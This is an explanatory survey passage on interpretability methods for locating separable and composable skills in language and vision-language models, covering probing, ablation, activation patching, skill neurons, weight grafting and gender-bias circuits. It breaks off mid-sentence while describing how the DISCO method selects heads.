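# Whether language models learn separable, recombinable skills, and how such skills are detected

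## What a skill is and how researchers look for one inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict which word comes next. Nobody programs it with separate routines for grammar, rhetoric or arithmetic, yet trained models write metaphors, follow syllogisms and solve sums. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, try to find out whether such abilities correspond to distinct parts of the network. Related research tests whether models can combine abilities in ways that never appeared in their training text.

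*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can write text that combines randomly chosen skills. A slightly simplified version of one request is to write three sentences about duelling that use a metaphor and show self-serving bias, the human tendency to credit oneself for success and blame circumstances for failure. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered the full request with a duellist who called the fight a "dance with steel" and thought defeat possible only "due to an uneven battlefield, not my inadequacy".

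That answer raises two independent questions. The first is whether the model uses some parts for metaphors and others for self-serving excuses, or whether every part contributes to everything it does. The second is whether a metaphor about swordplay already appeared next to such an excuse somewhere in the training text, or whether the model combined them for the first time. A model could have separate parts for each skill but use them only in familiar combinations, or it could produce new combinations using parts that all serve many skills.

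### What counts as a skill

A skill is an ability that a model applies across many different inputs, such as using a metaphor or reversing a string of letters. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France is a stored fact, not a skill. *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models* (Li and Li, 2026) adds that a skill serves a single purpose and can combine with others. In its example, a model needs two skills, counting objects and judging their positions, to say how many apples lie to the left of a box.

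This leaves open how finely to divide skills. Recognising a metaphor and writing one might be one skill or two. Researchers list skills by hand, from textbooks or existing tests, and a network that learned from raw text may not divide its work the same way. If they can't find a part of the model that handles metaphor, the model may have no distinct parts, or it may have parts that don't match the category "metaphor".

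"Bias" can mean either a bias the model depicts or a prejudice of its own. Depicting a self-serving bias is a writing skill, which the model uses when a user asks for a duellist who reasons badly. A model's own prejudice is a tendency in its outputs that nobody requested, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman. Researchers use much the same tools to look for the components behind both, but the components that help a model portray a biased character may be unrelated to its own prejudice.

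### What there is to search

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block made of neurons, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total. If h is the vector at some position, then after layer ℓ

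h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

The model uses the last total to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The network's weights are the numbers that govern all these steps. Training adjusts them so that the actual next token scores higher, and they stay fixed afterward. A component is any part that a researcher can single out and alter, such as a neuron, a head, a layer or a set of weights. Its activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

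This training does not reward a model for organizing its computation into neat parts. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out that the boundaries engineers drew, such as those between layers, may not match the units in which the network computes, and that some known mechanisms span several layers. Neurons are also awkward units because many respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to people, a property called polysemanticity.

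The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more almost perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a model could give each feature its own direction with only a little interference between them. Each neuron would then take part in many features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Neurons with several roles can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give every feature its own.

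Switching off a "metaphor neuron" may switch off other things too, so researchers also look for directions in the space of activations, and for subspaces, which are sets of a few such directions.

### Probing: is the information there?

To build a probe for metaphor, a researcher collects sentences that people have labelled as metaphorical or literal, runs each through the model and records the activation vector at one layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. The simplest kind is a linear classifier, which computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and w and b are learned, and classifies the sentence as metaphorical when the result is positive. The researcher tests the classifier on sentences that were not used to train it.

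High accuracy shows that the label is recoverable from the activations, but the probe is also trained, and it may have learned the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which can memorise that "walk" is a verb without using any information the model encodes about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to check how much a probe can memorise. The real task was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the same set and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with the control task, so a probe can only succeed by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On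 vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0, which shows that the hidden layer had mostly added capacity to memorise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the check's assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. That success also depends on the activations, because activations that make a word easy to identify also make its random tag easy to look up. Hewitt and Liang suspected something similar when ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but clearly lower selectivity. Low selectivity is therefore not conclusive evidence that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations.

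Researchers now design control tasks around the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore also trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

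Even a selective probe may detect information that the model never uses. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Researchers have to intervene on a model to learn which information it uses.

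### Ablation: does the skill suffer without it?

Ablation means switching off a component and seeing which behaviour gets worse. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) sets the output of one unit to zero, measures the change in accuracy on each grammatical phenomenon in a grammar test, then restores the unit and moves on to the next. Some researchers replace the component's activation with its average, or with its activation on an unrelated text, instead of zero.

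Researchers can also remove a direction. If w is the direction that a probe found, subtracting (h·w / ‖w‖²) w from the activation h removes the component of h along w and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers call this amnesic probing, and it lets them test whether the model uses the information that the probe showed was present.

If metaphors get worse after an ablation, the removed part mattered in some way to metaphors, but it may have mattered to everything else the model does. The model can also fail simply because it was never trained with a part missing. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed weights in five models of about a billion weights each and scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damage to feed-forward blocks produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses and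 damage to attention did so in 56.8%, but the mix of symptoms differed. Feed-forward damage led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention damage did more harm to fluency and the sound-structure of words. Despite these differences, Roll and colleagues treat the damage as a stress test and do not infer a component's normal function from it.

Two controls help distinguish the loss of a particular skill from general damage to the model. One is to remove randomly chosen components and subtract the resulting drop in performance. Li and Li match their random components to the selected heads in number, range of layers and position in the text. The other is to test skills that the removal should leave intact.

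A skill also has to work across inputs. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compares sets of attention heads whose removal pushed a model's text towards a chosen impairment on one of two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. Only one of 18 such sets produced its impairment on both tasks, which testing on a single task would not have revealed.

Ablation can also miss a part that matters, because the rest of the network can make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this for factual recall, where ablating one attention layer made another increase its contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the score of the correct next word, but replacing its output lowers that score by only 0.2, later components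 have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair across several families of models, though it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and they doubted that it had a single cause.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think it does have one. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the whole effect. Rather than only removing the signal in these core neurons, they turned it down by degrees. Let λ be its strength, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for a reversed one. The contribution of a later neuron or direction then followed a straight line,

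E(λ) = own + γλ,

in 68 of the 81 cases that they tested. In 52 of these γ was negative, which means that the later part had been pulling against the core all along. Remove the core and this opposition lapses, which from outside looks like a rescue. On this account nothing switches on after the damage. The evidence covers one kind of judgement and a small circuit in the older model GPT-2, so it may not explain all the repair that others have seen.

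On either account, the drop in performance after an ablation understates what the component did. The components that compensate for the loss are also hard to identify. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested eight heads in GPT-2 small already known to back up three others. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model barely distinguished the eight from the rest, scoring 0.60, where chance is 0.5. After the three main heads were removed, ranking the remaining heads by how much their importance had grown scored 0.94.

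### Patching and steering: does changing it change the output?

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another run instead of deleting it. Imagine asking a model whether "Her argument was a sword" is figurative or literal, and then asking the same about "Her weapon was a sword". The researcher runs both prompts and stores the activations from the first. During a second run on the literal sentence, the researcher overwrites the output of one attention head with its stored value from the figurative sentence and lets the computation continue. If the answer swings towards "figurative", that head carries information which the model uses to decide. The size of the effect is the difference in some measure M of the output, for instance the score of "literal" minus the score of "figurative":

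effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run).

Patching does less general damage than deletion because the two sentences differ so little, and it tests whether a component's activation is enough to shift the answer. But it picks up any difference between the two runs, which may be unrelated to the skill. In Li and Li's example, the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a head that only helps the model print that letter will look essential to counting or any other skill being tested. Li and Li therefore vary the answer format and favour heads that matter in every version.

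A set of components may also be necessary for a skill without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Researchers test sufficiency by replacing the activations of everything outside the set and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues observe that a small set of components seldom passes tests of both necessity and sufficiency. They also observe that a circuit, which is a set of connected components proposed as the mechanism for a behaviour, typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in that behaviour.

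Steering changes a model's activations along a chosen direction. To find a direction for a property such as metaphor, the researcher averages the activations over texts that show the property and subtracts the average over texts that lack it, which gives a vector v. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activation h at one layer, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the output grows more metaphorical as α rises, the direction has a causal influence on metaphor.

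A steering vector may also influence things other than the behaviour it targets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined 36 behaviours in the chat model Llama 2 7B and found that vectors that work on average can have no effect on particular inputs, or the opposite of the intended effect. Steering was more reliable where the individual pairs of examples differed in a consistent direction, and where examples with and without the behaviour lay well apart along v. Braun attributes the unreliability to the fact that a single straight line is often too crude an approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. A failed steering vector is therefore weak evidence that the model has no representation of a skill.

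### Separability

None of these methods can show that a skill has its own parts of the model if they are applied to that skill alone. Showing this requires testing at least two skills for a double dissociation, a comparison neuropsychologists have long used on patients. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) gives the example that some people with brain damage can speak but not sing, while others, with damage elsewhere, can sing but not speak. In a language model, a double dissociation means that removing the parts found for skill A harms A but spares B, while removing the parts found for B harms B but spares A.

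As an invented example, suppose an intact model scores 90% on both a metaphor test and a self-serving-bias test, and removing the same number of random parts lowers both scores to 86%.

| Parts removed | Metaphor test | Self-serving-bias test |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for metaphor | 52% | 86% |
| Those found for self-serving bias | 84% | 49% |

Removing the metaphor parts lowers the metaphor score by 38 points and the self-serving bias score by 4, a drop no larger than random damage would cause. Removing the self-serving bias parts lowers the metaphor score by 6 points and the self-serving bias score by 41. If the scores in the top row had been 52% and 50%, the "metaphor parts" would just be parts that the model needs for both tests.

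If the bottom row were 55% and 49% instead, and the top row stayed the same, metaphor would still fail on its own in one case. That would not establish that the two skills rely on separate parts, because metaphor might simply be more fragile, so that light damage spoils it and heavier damage spoils both. This one-sided result is called a single dissociation. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) found one by removing each hidden unit of a small network in turn. Errors on real and invented words rose together, and the rise was always slightly larger for the same type of word. A theory of two separate routes would have predicted that some removals would affect real words more and others would affect invented words more.

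Even a double dissociation does not prove that two skills rely on separate modules. Roll and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Plaut and Shallice in which graded damage to a small network produced crossed deficits, although the network had no separate modules. Separability is therefore best defined as the degree to which intervening on the parts found for a skill can change that skill while leaving others intact. Li and Li measure this with a numerical score.

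### Composability and new combinations

Composability is the degree to which skills, or the parts found for them, work together on a task that needs several at once. Separable skills may not be composable. In GPT-4's answer, the metaphor is part of the boast, since the "dance with steel" is what the duellist is certain to win. If the parts worked individually but could not contribute to the same sentence, they would produce a metaphor followed by an unrelated excuse.

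Whether the result is new depends on what it is compared with. A model might reproduce a duelling passage from its training text. It might apply a known skill to a new input, such as writing a metaphor about a sport it has never seen described that way, after seeing thousands of other metaphors. Or it might combine skills that never occurred together in its training text, which is called compositional generalisation. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from test scores alone. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that solutions to problems from the programming contest Codeforces had leaked into GPT-4's training data, and that the model did much worse on problems whose solutions had not leaked.

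The best-known sceptical position is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", a phrase Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. On this view, a model strings together linguistic forms according to how they tended to combine in its training text, without reference to their meaning, and readers supply the meaning themselves. Such a model can do more than copy, because recombining familiar pieces according to their statistics often produces sentences that nobody has written before.

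Yu and colleagues chose a narrower, testable claim. They say a model goes beyond parroting when it correctly uses a combination of skills and topic that was absent from its training text. Success would be strong evidence against the idea that models depend on having seen each combination before. A critic whose objection concerns meaning could still accept that the combination was new and deny that the model understands a topic such as duelling.

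Millière and Buckner think that memorisation alone cannot account for everything these models do, but they also warn against inferring competence directly from performance. The same caution applies to failures. When Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for at most three sentences about duelling, it wrote four, but it corrected the length when they asked it to check its work.

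## Skill neurons and the components behind gender bias

Free-form writing is hard to score, so many searches for skills use tasks that end in a single label, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, took seven such tasks and looked for the skills behind them in individual neurons. They used RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in blanked-out words instead of predicting the next one. It has about 125 million weights, which is small by today's standards.

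### Neurons that predict a label

Wang and colleagues kept RoBERTa's weights fixed and trained a soft prompt, a block of 127 learned vectors placed before each review that leads the model to fill a blank with "Positive" or "Negative". Every position in RoBERTa's input can attend to every other, so a neuron's activation at a prompt position depends on the review that follows.

For each neuron in the feed-forward blocks, they averaged its activation at a prompt position over all the training reviews. This average is the neuron's baseline. On new reviews, they then counted how often the rule "above baseline means favourable" gave the right label. Call that share Acc. A neuron that is reliably low on favourable reviews is just as informative, so the predictivity score at that position is

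Pred = max(Acc, 1 − Acc).

Suppose a neuron exceeds its baseline on 90 of 100 favourable reviews and on 10 of 100 unfavourable ones. The rule labels 180 of the 200 correctly, so the neuron scores 90%. Wang and colleagues took each neuron's score at its best prompt position, averaged these scores over five separately trained prompts, and called the top-ranked neurons skill neurons. They split tasks with three labels into two yes-or-no questions and fed the best neuron for each question into a small classifier.

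The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the whole model and from the top one or two neurons.

| Task | Whole model, trained prompt | Top neurons, trained prompt | Top neurons, random prompt | Top neurons, random prompt, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 |
| Sentiment of tweets, three labels | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
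| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI), three labels | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 32.2 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 |
| News topics | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 |

One or two neurons did about as well as the whole model, except on tweets. The topic scores were near perfect partly because the questions were easy, since Wang and colleagues kept only two topics from each collection, such as business and sport.

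The last two columns are the paper's first evidence that the neurons date from pretraining, the model's original training on raw text. A prompt of random vectors contains no information about film reviews, yet with it the best neuron still reached 78.1% on SST-2, compared with 52.8% for the same search in a network with random weights. On tweets, the untrained network did as well as the trained one, so the argument fails there. The second piece of evidence is that disrupting the neurons found with soft prompts also damaged models adapted to a task in two other ways. Like soft prompts, both methods leave the neurons' weights fixed.

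Wang and colleagues added random noise to the activations of neurons, starting with the highest-ranked. On all seven tasks, this reduced accuracy much more than adding noise to randomly chosen neurons. Similar tasks gave similar rankings, and noise in the neurons ranked highest for film reviews reduced accuracy at classifying the sentiment of tweets far more than noise in random neurons. The rankings hardly depended on the words the model had to output. When random words replaced "Positive" and "Negative", the rankings from different label words still correlated at 0.87 on average.

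They also tried the reverse, keeping only the best 2% of neurons active in the top nine layers, freezing the rest at their baselines and training a prompt for the reduced model. It scored 89.3% on SST-2, 2.5 points below the intact model, and 70.0% on MNLI, nearly 7 points below. A small share of neurons is therefore nearly enough for simple sentiment classification, but less so for inference between sentences.

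Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the search in RoBERTa and extended it to T5, a model that encodes its whole input before it generates an answer. In both models, zeroing the most predictive neurons lowered accuracy much more than zeroing random ones. They then tested both models on adversarial test sets, where small changes such as typos or synonyms mislead a model without changing the meaning. RoBERTa's accuracy at recognising paraphrased questions fell from 87.1% to 37.2%, and T5's from 88.7% to 59.2%.

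In T5, neurons that predicted the label on ordinary text tended to predict it on adversarial text as well, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.84. In RoBERTa, these correlations were close to zero. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that T5 may be more robust to adversarial text because it keeps using the same neurons. But the attacks in the test sets targeted RoBERTa and its relative BERT, which alone could explain T5's advantage.

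On the adversarial sets, the most predictive neurons were more accurate than the model. Ackermann and Ohmer conclude that the model may not rely on a highly predictive neuron. Like high probe accuracy, a high predictivity score therefore doesn't show that the model uses what was measured, and the causal claim depends on the noise and zeroing experiments.

### Grafting: a skill as a set of weights

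Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, object that a neuron's activation depends on the input and on a large number of other weights, so naming the neuron does not say where the skill resides. They looked for the weights instead. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which means that they continued its training on one task and let all the weights change, and then searched for the few changes that mattered. Let θ_pre be the weights before fine-tuning, θ_ft the weights after it, and γ a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to reset. The grafted model is

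θ(γ) = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. An optimisation procedure picks γ so that the grafted model does well on the task with very few 1s. The obvious shortcut, keeping the weights that moved furthest, worked much worse at this size.

Fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. Average accuracy was 91.3% on tasks with one input sentence, against 92% for the fully fine-tuned model, and 80.9% on tasks with two, against 84.3%. The grafted models were also much less overconfident in their wrong answers, so some of the discarded changes had made the fine-tuned model more overconfident.

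How compact the skill is depends partly on the training method. These results came from models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained on a single task with AdamW, a widely used alternative, they found a small region that worked only if they added a penalty on the total distance the weights moved.

They then trained one model on eight tasks together and searched for a region for each. The regions barely overlapped, and grafting one of them improved performance on its own task and a few closely related ones. This benefit could be one-way, as when the region for one paraphrase test improved performance on another but not the reverse. When they grafted the regions for several tasks at once, the model kept around 70% of the gains on those tasks, though nobody had trained the regions to work together. Ten more training steps raised that to about 80%.

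This comes closer to separable and composable parts than the work on skill neurons does. But grafting isolates only what fine-tuning added to a model that could already read English. If Wang and colleagues are right that most of the ability comes from pretraining, changing a few thousand weights may be enough because they only have to connect an existing ability to new labels.

### Tracing gender bias

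A model picks up its own bias during pretraining along with everything else, so there is no such before and after. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) traced gender bias through GPT-2 with a method from medical statistics. A drug may act on a patient directly, and also indirectly, by causing headaches that make the patient take aspirin. In their analysis, changing the input corresponds to giving the drug, and a component of the model corresponds to the aspirin.

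After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that" the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the change is

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

To find the indirect effect through one component, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the component the activation it has when the prompt contains "man". This is a form of activation patching. To find the direct effect, they replaced "nurse" with "man" in the prompt but held the component at its "nurse" activation.

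The experiments on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six of those 10 were in layers 4 and 5. In the experiments on professions, changing a tiny fraction of the neurons also had as much effect as changing all of them, and most of those neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer. "Neuron" here means one coordinate of a word's vector at some layer, not a unit inside a feed-forward block as in the work on RoBERTa. A network with random weights showed almost no effect, so the bias came from training.

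The choice of "man" creates a difficulty because "man" is linked to "he" by definition, whereas "nurse" is linked to "she" only by stereotype. Components that handle gender in general would therefore score as high in the professions experiment as components that encode the stereotype about nurses.

### How concentrated and how stable

Later studies mostly rank edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. Llama-2 7B has more than half a million candidate edges, too many to patch one at a time. Edge attribution patching estimates each edge's effect from a few runs. It multiplies the change in activation between an original and an altered prompt by the gradient, which is how sensitive the bias measure is to that activation.

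Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, applied this to two sizes of GPT-2 and to Llama-2. They compared prompts such as "Afghan people are so" with versions in which "Abc" or "Emirati" replaced the nationality, and did the same for gender with professions. They had to remove up to 40% of the ranked edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large, to lower the bias measure by 90%. They describe the bias as highly localised, which seems overstated given how many edges they had to remove, although the top edges did cluster in certain layers.

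Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, report much stronger concentration for a related bias, the tendency to continue "we" prompts more positively than "they" prompts. Across four models, the top 1 to 5% of edges accounted for most of the total attribution score. But that score is only an estimate, and when they patched the top 1% of edges and measured the bias itself, it fell by amounts ranging from 3.2% in GPT-2 Small to 35.6% in Llama-3 8B. When they kept only the top 30 edges, the measure of positivity towards "we" was 61 to 86% lower than in the intact model. The top edges therefore matter more than others, but they do not form a small circuit that produces the bias by itself.

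The top edges also change with the prompt's wording and with further training. Chandna and colleagues found that putting "As expected," in front of the nationality prompt produced a largely different set of top edges, though the gender edges were more stable across sentences. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test prompts, also changed the sets. Prama and colleagues measured how many of the 300 top edges behind positivity towards "we" remained after fine-tuning. After training on Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of them and Llama-2 7B kept 2%. After training meant to reduce the bias, GPT-2 Small kept 98% and Llama-3 8B kept none, yet Llama-3 8B kept 84% of the edges that ranked highest for the "we" and "they" measures combined. Such large differences between closely related rankings suggest that the changes come partly from the ranking method, not only from the model.

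### What else breaks

Chandna and colleagues replaced the activations on the edges ranked highest for bias with those from an altered prompt, then retested the models on judging grammar and recognising names. In GPT-2 Small, nationality bias fell by 35.9%, grammar performance by 22.6% and name recognition by 20.4%. In Llama-2, with the "As expected" prompt, bias fell by 35.4% and the other two scores barely changed. In the same model, gender bias fell by 28.8% and performance on each test by about 6%. In GPT-2 Large, one intervention increased the bias by 8.9%.

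Prama and colleagues compared their interventions with patching the same number of random edges. In Llama-3 8B, patching random edges lowered the bias measure by 9.9%, compared with 35.6% for the chosen edges, so the chosen edges were connected to the bias. Both interventions also worsened performance on grammar, common-sense completion and especially the prediction of ordinary text, so some of the fall in bias may reflect a general loss of ability.

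In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) compared two ways of choosing neurons in three newer models. One picks neurons that are active on stereotyped sentences but not on Wikipedia text. The other raises a neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value and adds up how much each step increases the model's preference for the stereotyped answer over its alternative. They then switched off the chosen neurons and tested the models on questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, so the correct response is "unknown".

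| Model | Fall in bias, neurons chosen by activity | Fall in bias, neurons chosen by contribution | Loss on general knowledge after removing the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 85% | 10.3 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1% | 22% | 4.4 points |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5% | 26% | 1.5 points |

Being active in the presence of stereotypes was a poor guide to causing them. The comparison is a little unfair to the first method, because Wikipedia also differs from the stereotyped sentences in style, and some of the neurons it selected may respond to that. The 85% for Llama needs caution as well. The bias score is

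(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped choices − 1),

where the share counts only answers that name one of the two people in the question. A model that picked between them at random would score zero, so a damaged model can look like a fair one.

Gamboa and colleagues also found that different kinds of bias, such as those about age and disability, shared 11% to 81% of their top neurons. Chandna and colleagues had found hardly any overlap between the edges involved in gender bias and those involved in nationality bias. The two studies used different models, units and methods, and it remains unclear whether different social biases rely on the same components.

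Removing neurons that contribute to gender bias can also damage a model's knowledge of factual gender, which tests of grammar and general knowledge can miss. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, separated stereotype from fact with pairs such as "The nurse is nice, isn't" and "The woman is nice, isn't". A model without gender bias should favour "she" only after the second. In Llama-3.1-8B, they zeroed the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, but the average probability of the factually correct answer also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. The intact model made no errors on the factual prompts, while the altered model chose the wrong gender in 5.5% of them. A benchmark that contains only stereotypes would show an improvement because it would not measure these factual errors.

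The connections overlapped in the same way. Veloso and Schütze looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour on each type of prompt. The circuit found for inferring gender from stereotyped words such as "nurse" also fully reproduced the model's performance on pronouns such as "she". Their results show no double dissociation, because removing the parts found for stereotypes also makes the model worse at inferring gender from pronouns. They confirm the worry about replacing "nurse" with "man", since much of what a search for gender bias finds is the model's knowledge of gender.

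However, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes 2025 work by Yang and colleagues, who masked a small set of biased attention heads and reduced measured bias with little loss of overall performance. Masking heads may have fewer side effects than masking neurons or edges. But overall performance is a coarse measure, and it might not reveal that a model had become less likely to use "she" for a woman.

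### From predicting a label to having a skill

Skill neurons pass more tests than neurons that are merely active around stereotypes. Disrupting them hurts task performance more than disrupting random neurons does, and they matter across several tasks of the same type, which fits the idea of a skill as something a model applies to many inputs. But they could still be carrying a result computed elsewhere in the network, because adding noise to such neurons would also lower accuracy. All the tasks are classification tasks, so a neuron that separates good reviews from bad ones may contribute nothing when a model has to write a negative review.

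Grafting kept the damage closest to its target, perhaps because Panigrahi and colleagues could restore each weight outside the chosen region to its value before fine-tuning. This left a working model that lacked only the new training. Researchers who remove gender bias have to alter computations that the model still needs, because no earlier version of GPT-2 or Llama had learned to refer to a woman as "she" without also learning the stereotype about nurses.

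## Attention heads chosen to serve one visual skill and not others

After removing stereotype neurons, Veloso and Schütze tested the model's factual knowledge of gender and found that the removal had damaged it. Li and Li include this kind of test in the search itself. Their method, DISCO ("disentangled and composable skill mechanisms"), looks for attention heads that affect one skill much more than any other. They applied it to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models convert the image into vectors, which a language model processes alongside the words of the question. Attention heads carry information from the image to the answer.

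The four skills are counting objects, judging their positions, comparing their sizes and comparing their distances. The questions are about real photographs and come from a hand-written collection introduced in *SPHERE* (Zhang, Ng and colleagues, 2024).

### Why the most influential heads are a poor choice

Most searches for skill heads, like those for skill neurons, rank components by one skill at a time. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In the model InstructBLIP, removing the ten most helpful heads lowered accuracy on questions about relations between objects from 88.6% to 77.8%, while removing ten random heads raised it slightly, to 89.5%.

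A head can matter to counting because it does something that many visual tasks require. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that some early heads involved in counting attend to objects and extract basic attributes such as colour and shape. A model presumably also needs to do this to compare sizes. If one head scored 4 for counting and 3.8 for size, and another scored 1.2 and 0.1, a ranking by counting would put the first far ahead, although only the second would let a researcher alter counting with little effect on size judgements.

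A head can also appear to matter for counting when it only helps the model write down its answer. In a multiple-choice question, the model has to find the right option and then output its letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found heads in the 70-billion-weight language model Chinchilla that attend to the letter of the correct option and copy it to the output. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that probes on newer models could detect which option the model had chosen as soon as it had read all the options, but could detect the letter only near the point of answering.

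If the questions for every skill use lettered answers, a head that only delivers the letter will affect every skill, so comparing skills exposes it. The comparison doesn't help if each skill has its own answer format. In SPHERE, counting questions originally required a number while the other three skills used multiple choice, so a head that only helped write digits would have looked perfectly specialised for counting. A similar problem affects *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026), which found largely distinct heads for locating an object and for judging a spatial relation. The first task required coordinates and the second a choice between two answers, so some of the heads may differ only because the answer formats do. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson observed an effect of format directly in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), where a vector built from the most influential heads on multiple-choice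 prompts made a language model more likely to write an opening bracket.

### How DISCO scores and selects heads

For each question, Li and Li used an image-editing model to make a second picture with a different right answer, such as one with three people instead of four. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues had introduced such counterfactual pairs in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) to replace random noise, which can produce misleading results because it puts a model into states that ordinary inputs never cause. Li and Li also made cartoon and oil-painting versions of the pictures and asked for answers both in words ("4 people") and as labels ("B").

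They then ran the model on the original picture while giving one head the output it had produced on the edited picture, a form of activation patching. Let y⁺ be the right answer for the original picture and y⁻ the right answer for the edited one. The effect of head h on question i is

Δ(i,h) = [logit(y⁻) − logit(y⁺)] after patching − [logit(y⁻) − logit(y⁺)] before patching.

A positive value means that the head's output pushed the model towards the edited picture's answer. The head's raw score for a skill is

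average of Δ × share of questions on which Δ is positive.

The second factor penalises heads that work in only one format. If a head has an effect of 2 on every question with labels and 0 on every question with words, its average is 1 but its score is 0.5. A head with an effect of 1 on every question has the same average but a score of 1. The penalty is partial, so a head with a very large effect in one format can still score well.

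Raw scores for different skills are not directly comparable, because one skill may be easier to disrupt than another. Li and Li therefore subtract the average over all heads for that skill and divide by the standard deviation. This gives the standardised score R(h,k) of head h for skill k. They select the head for skill k if

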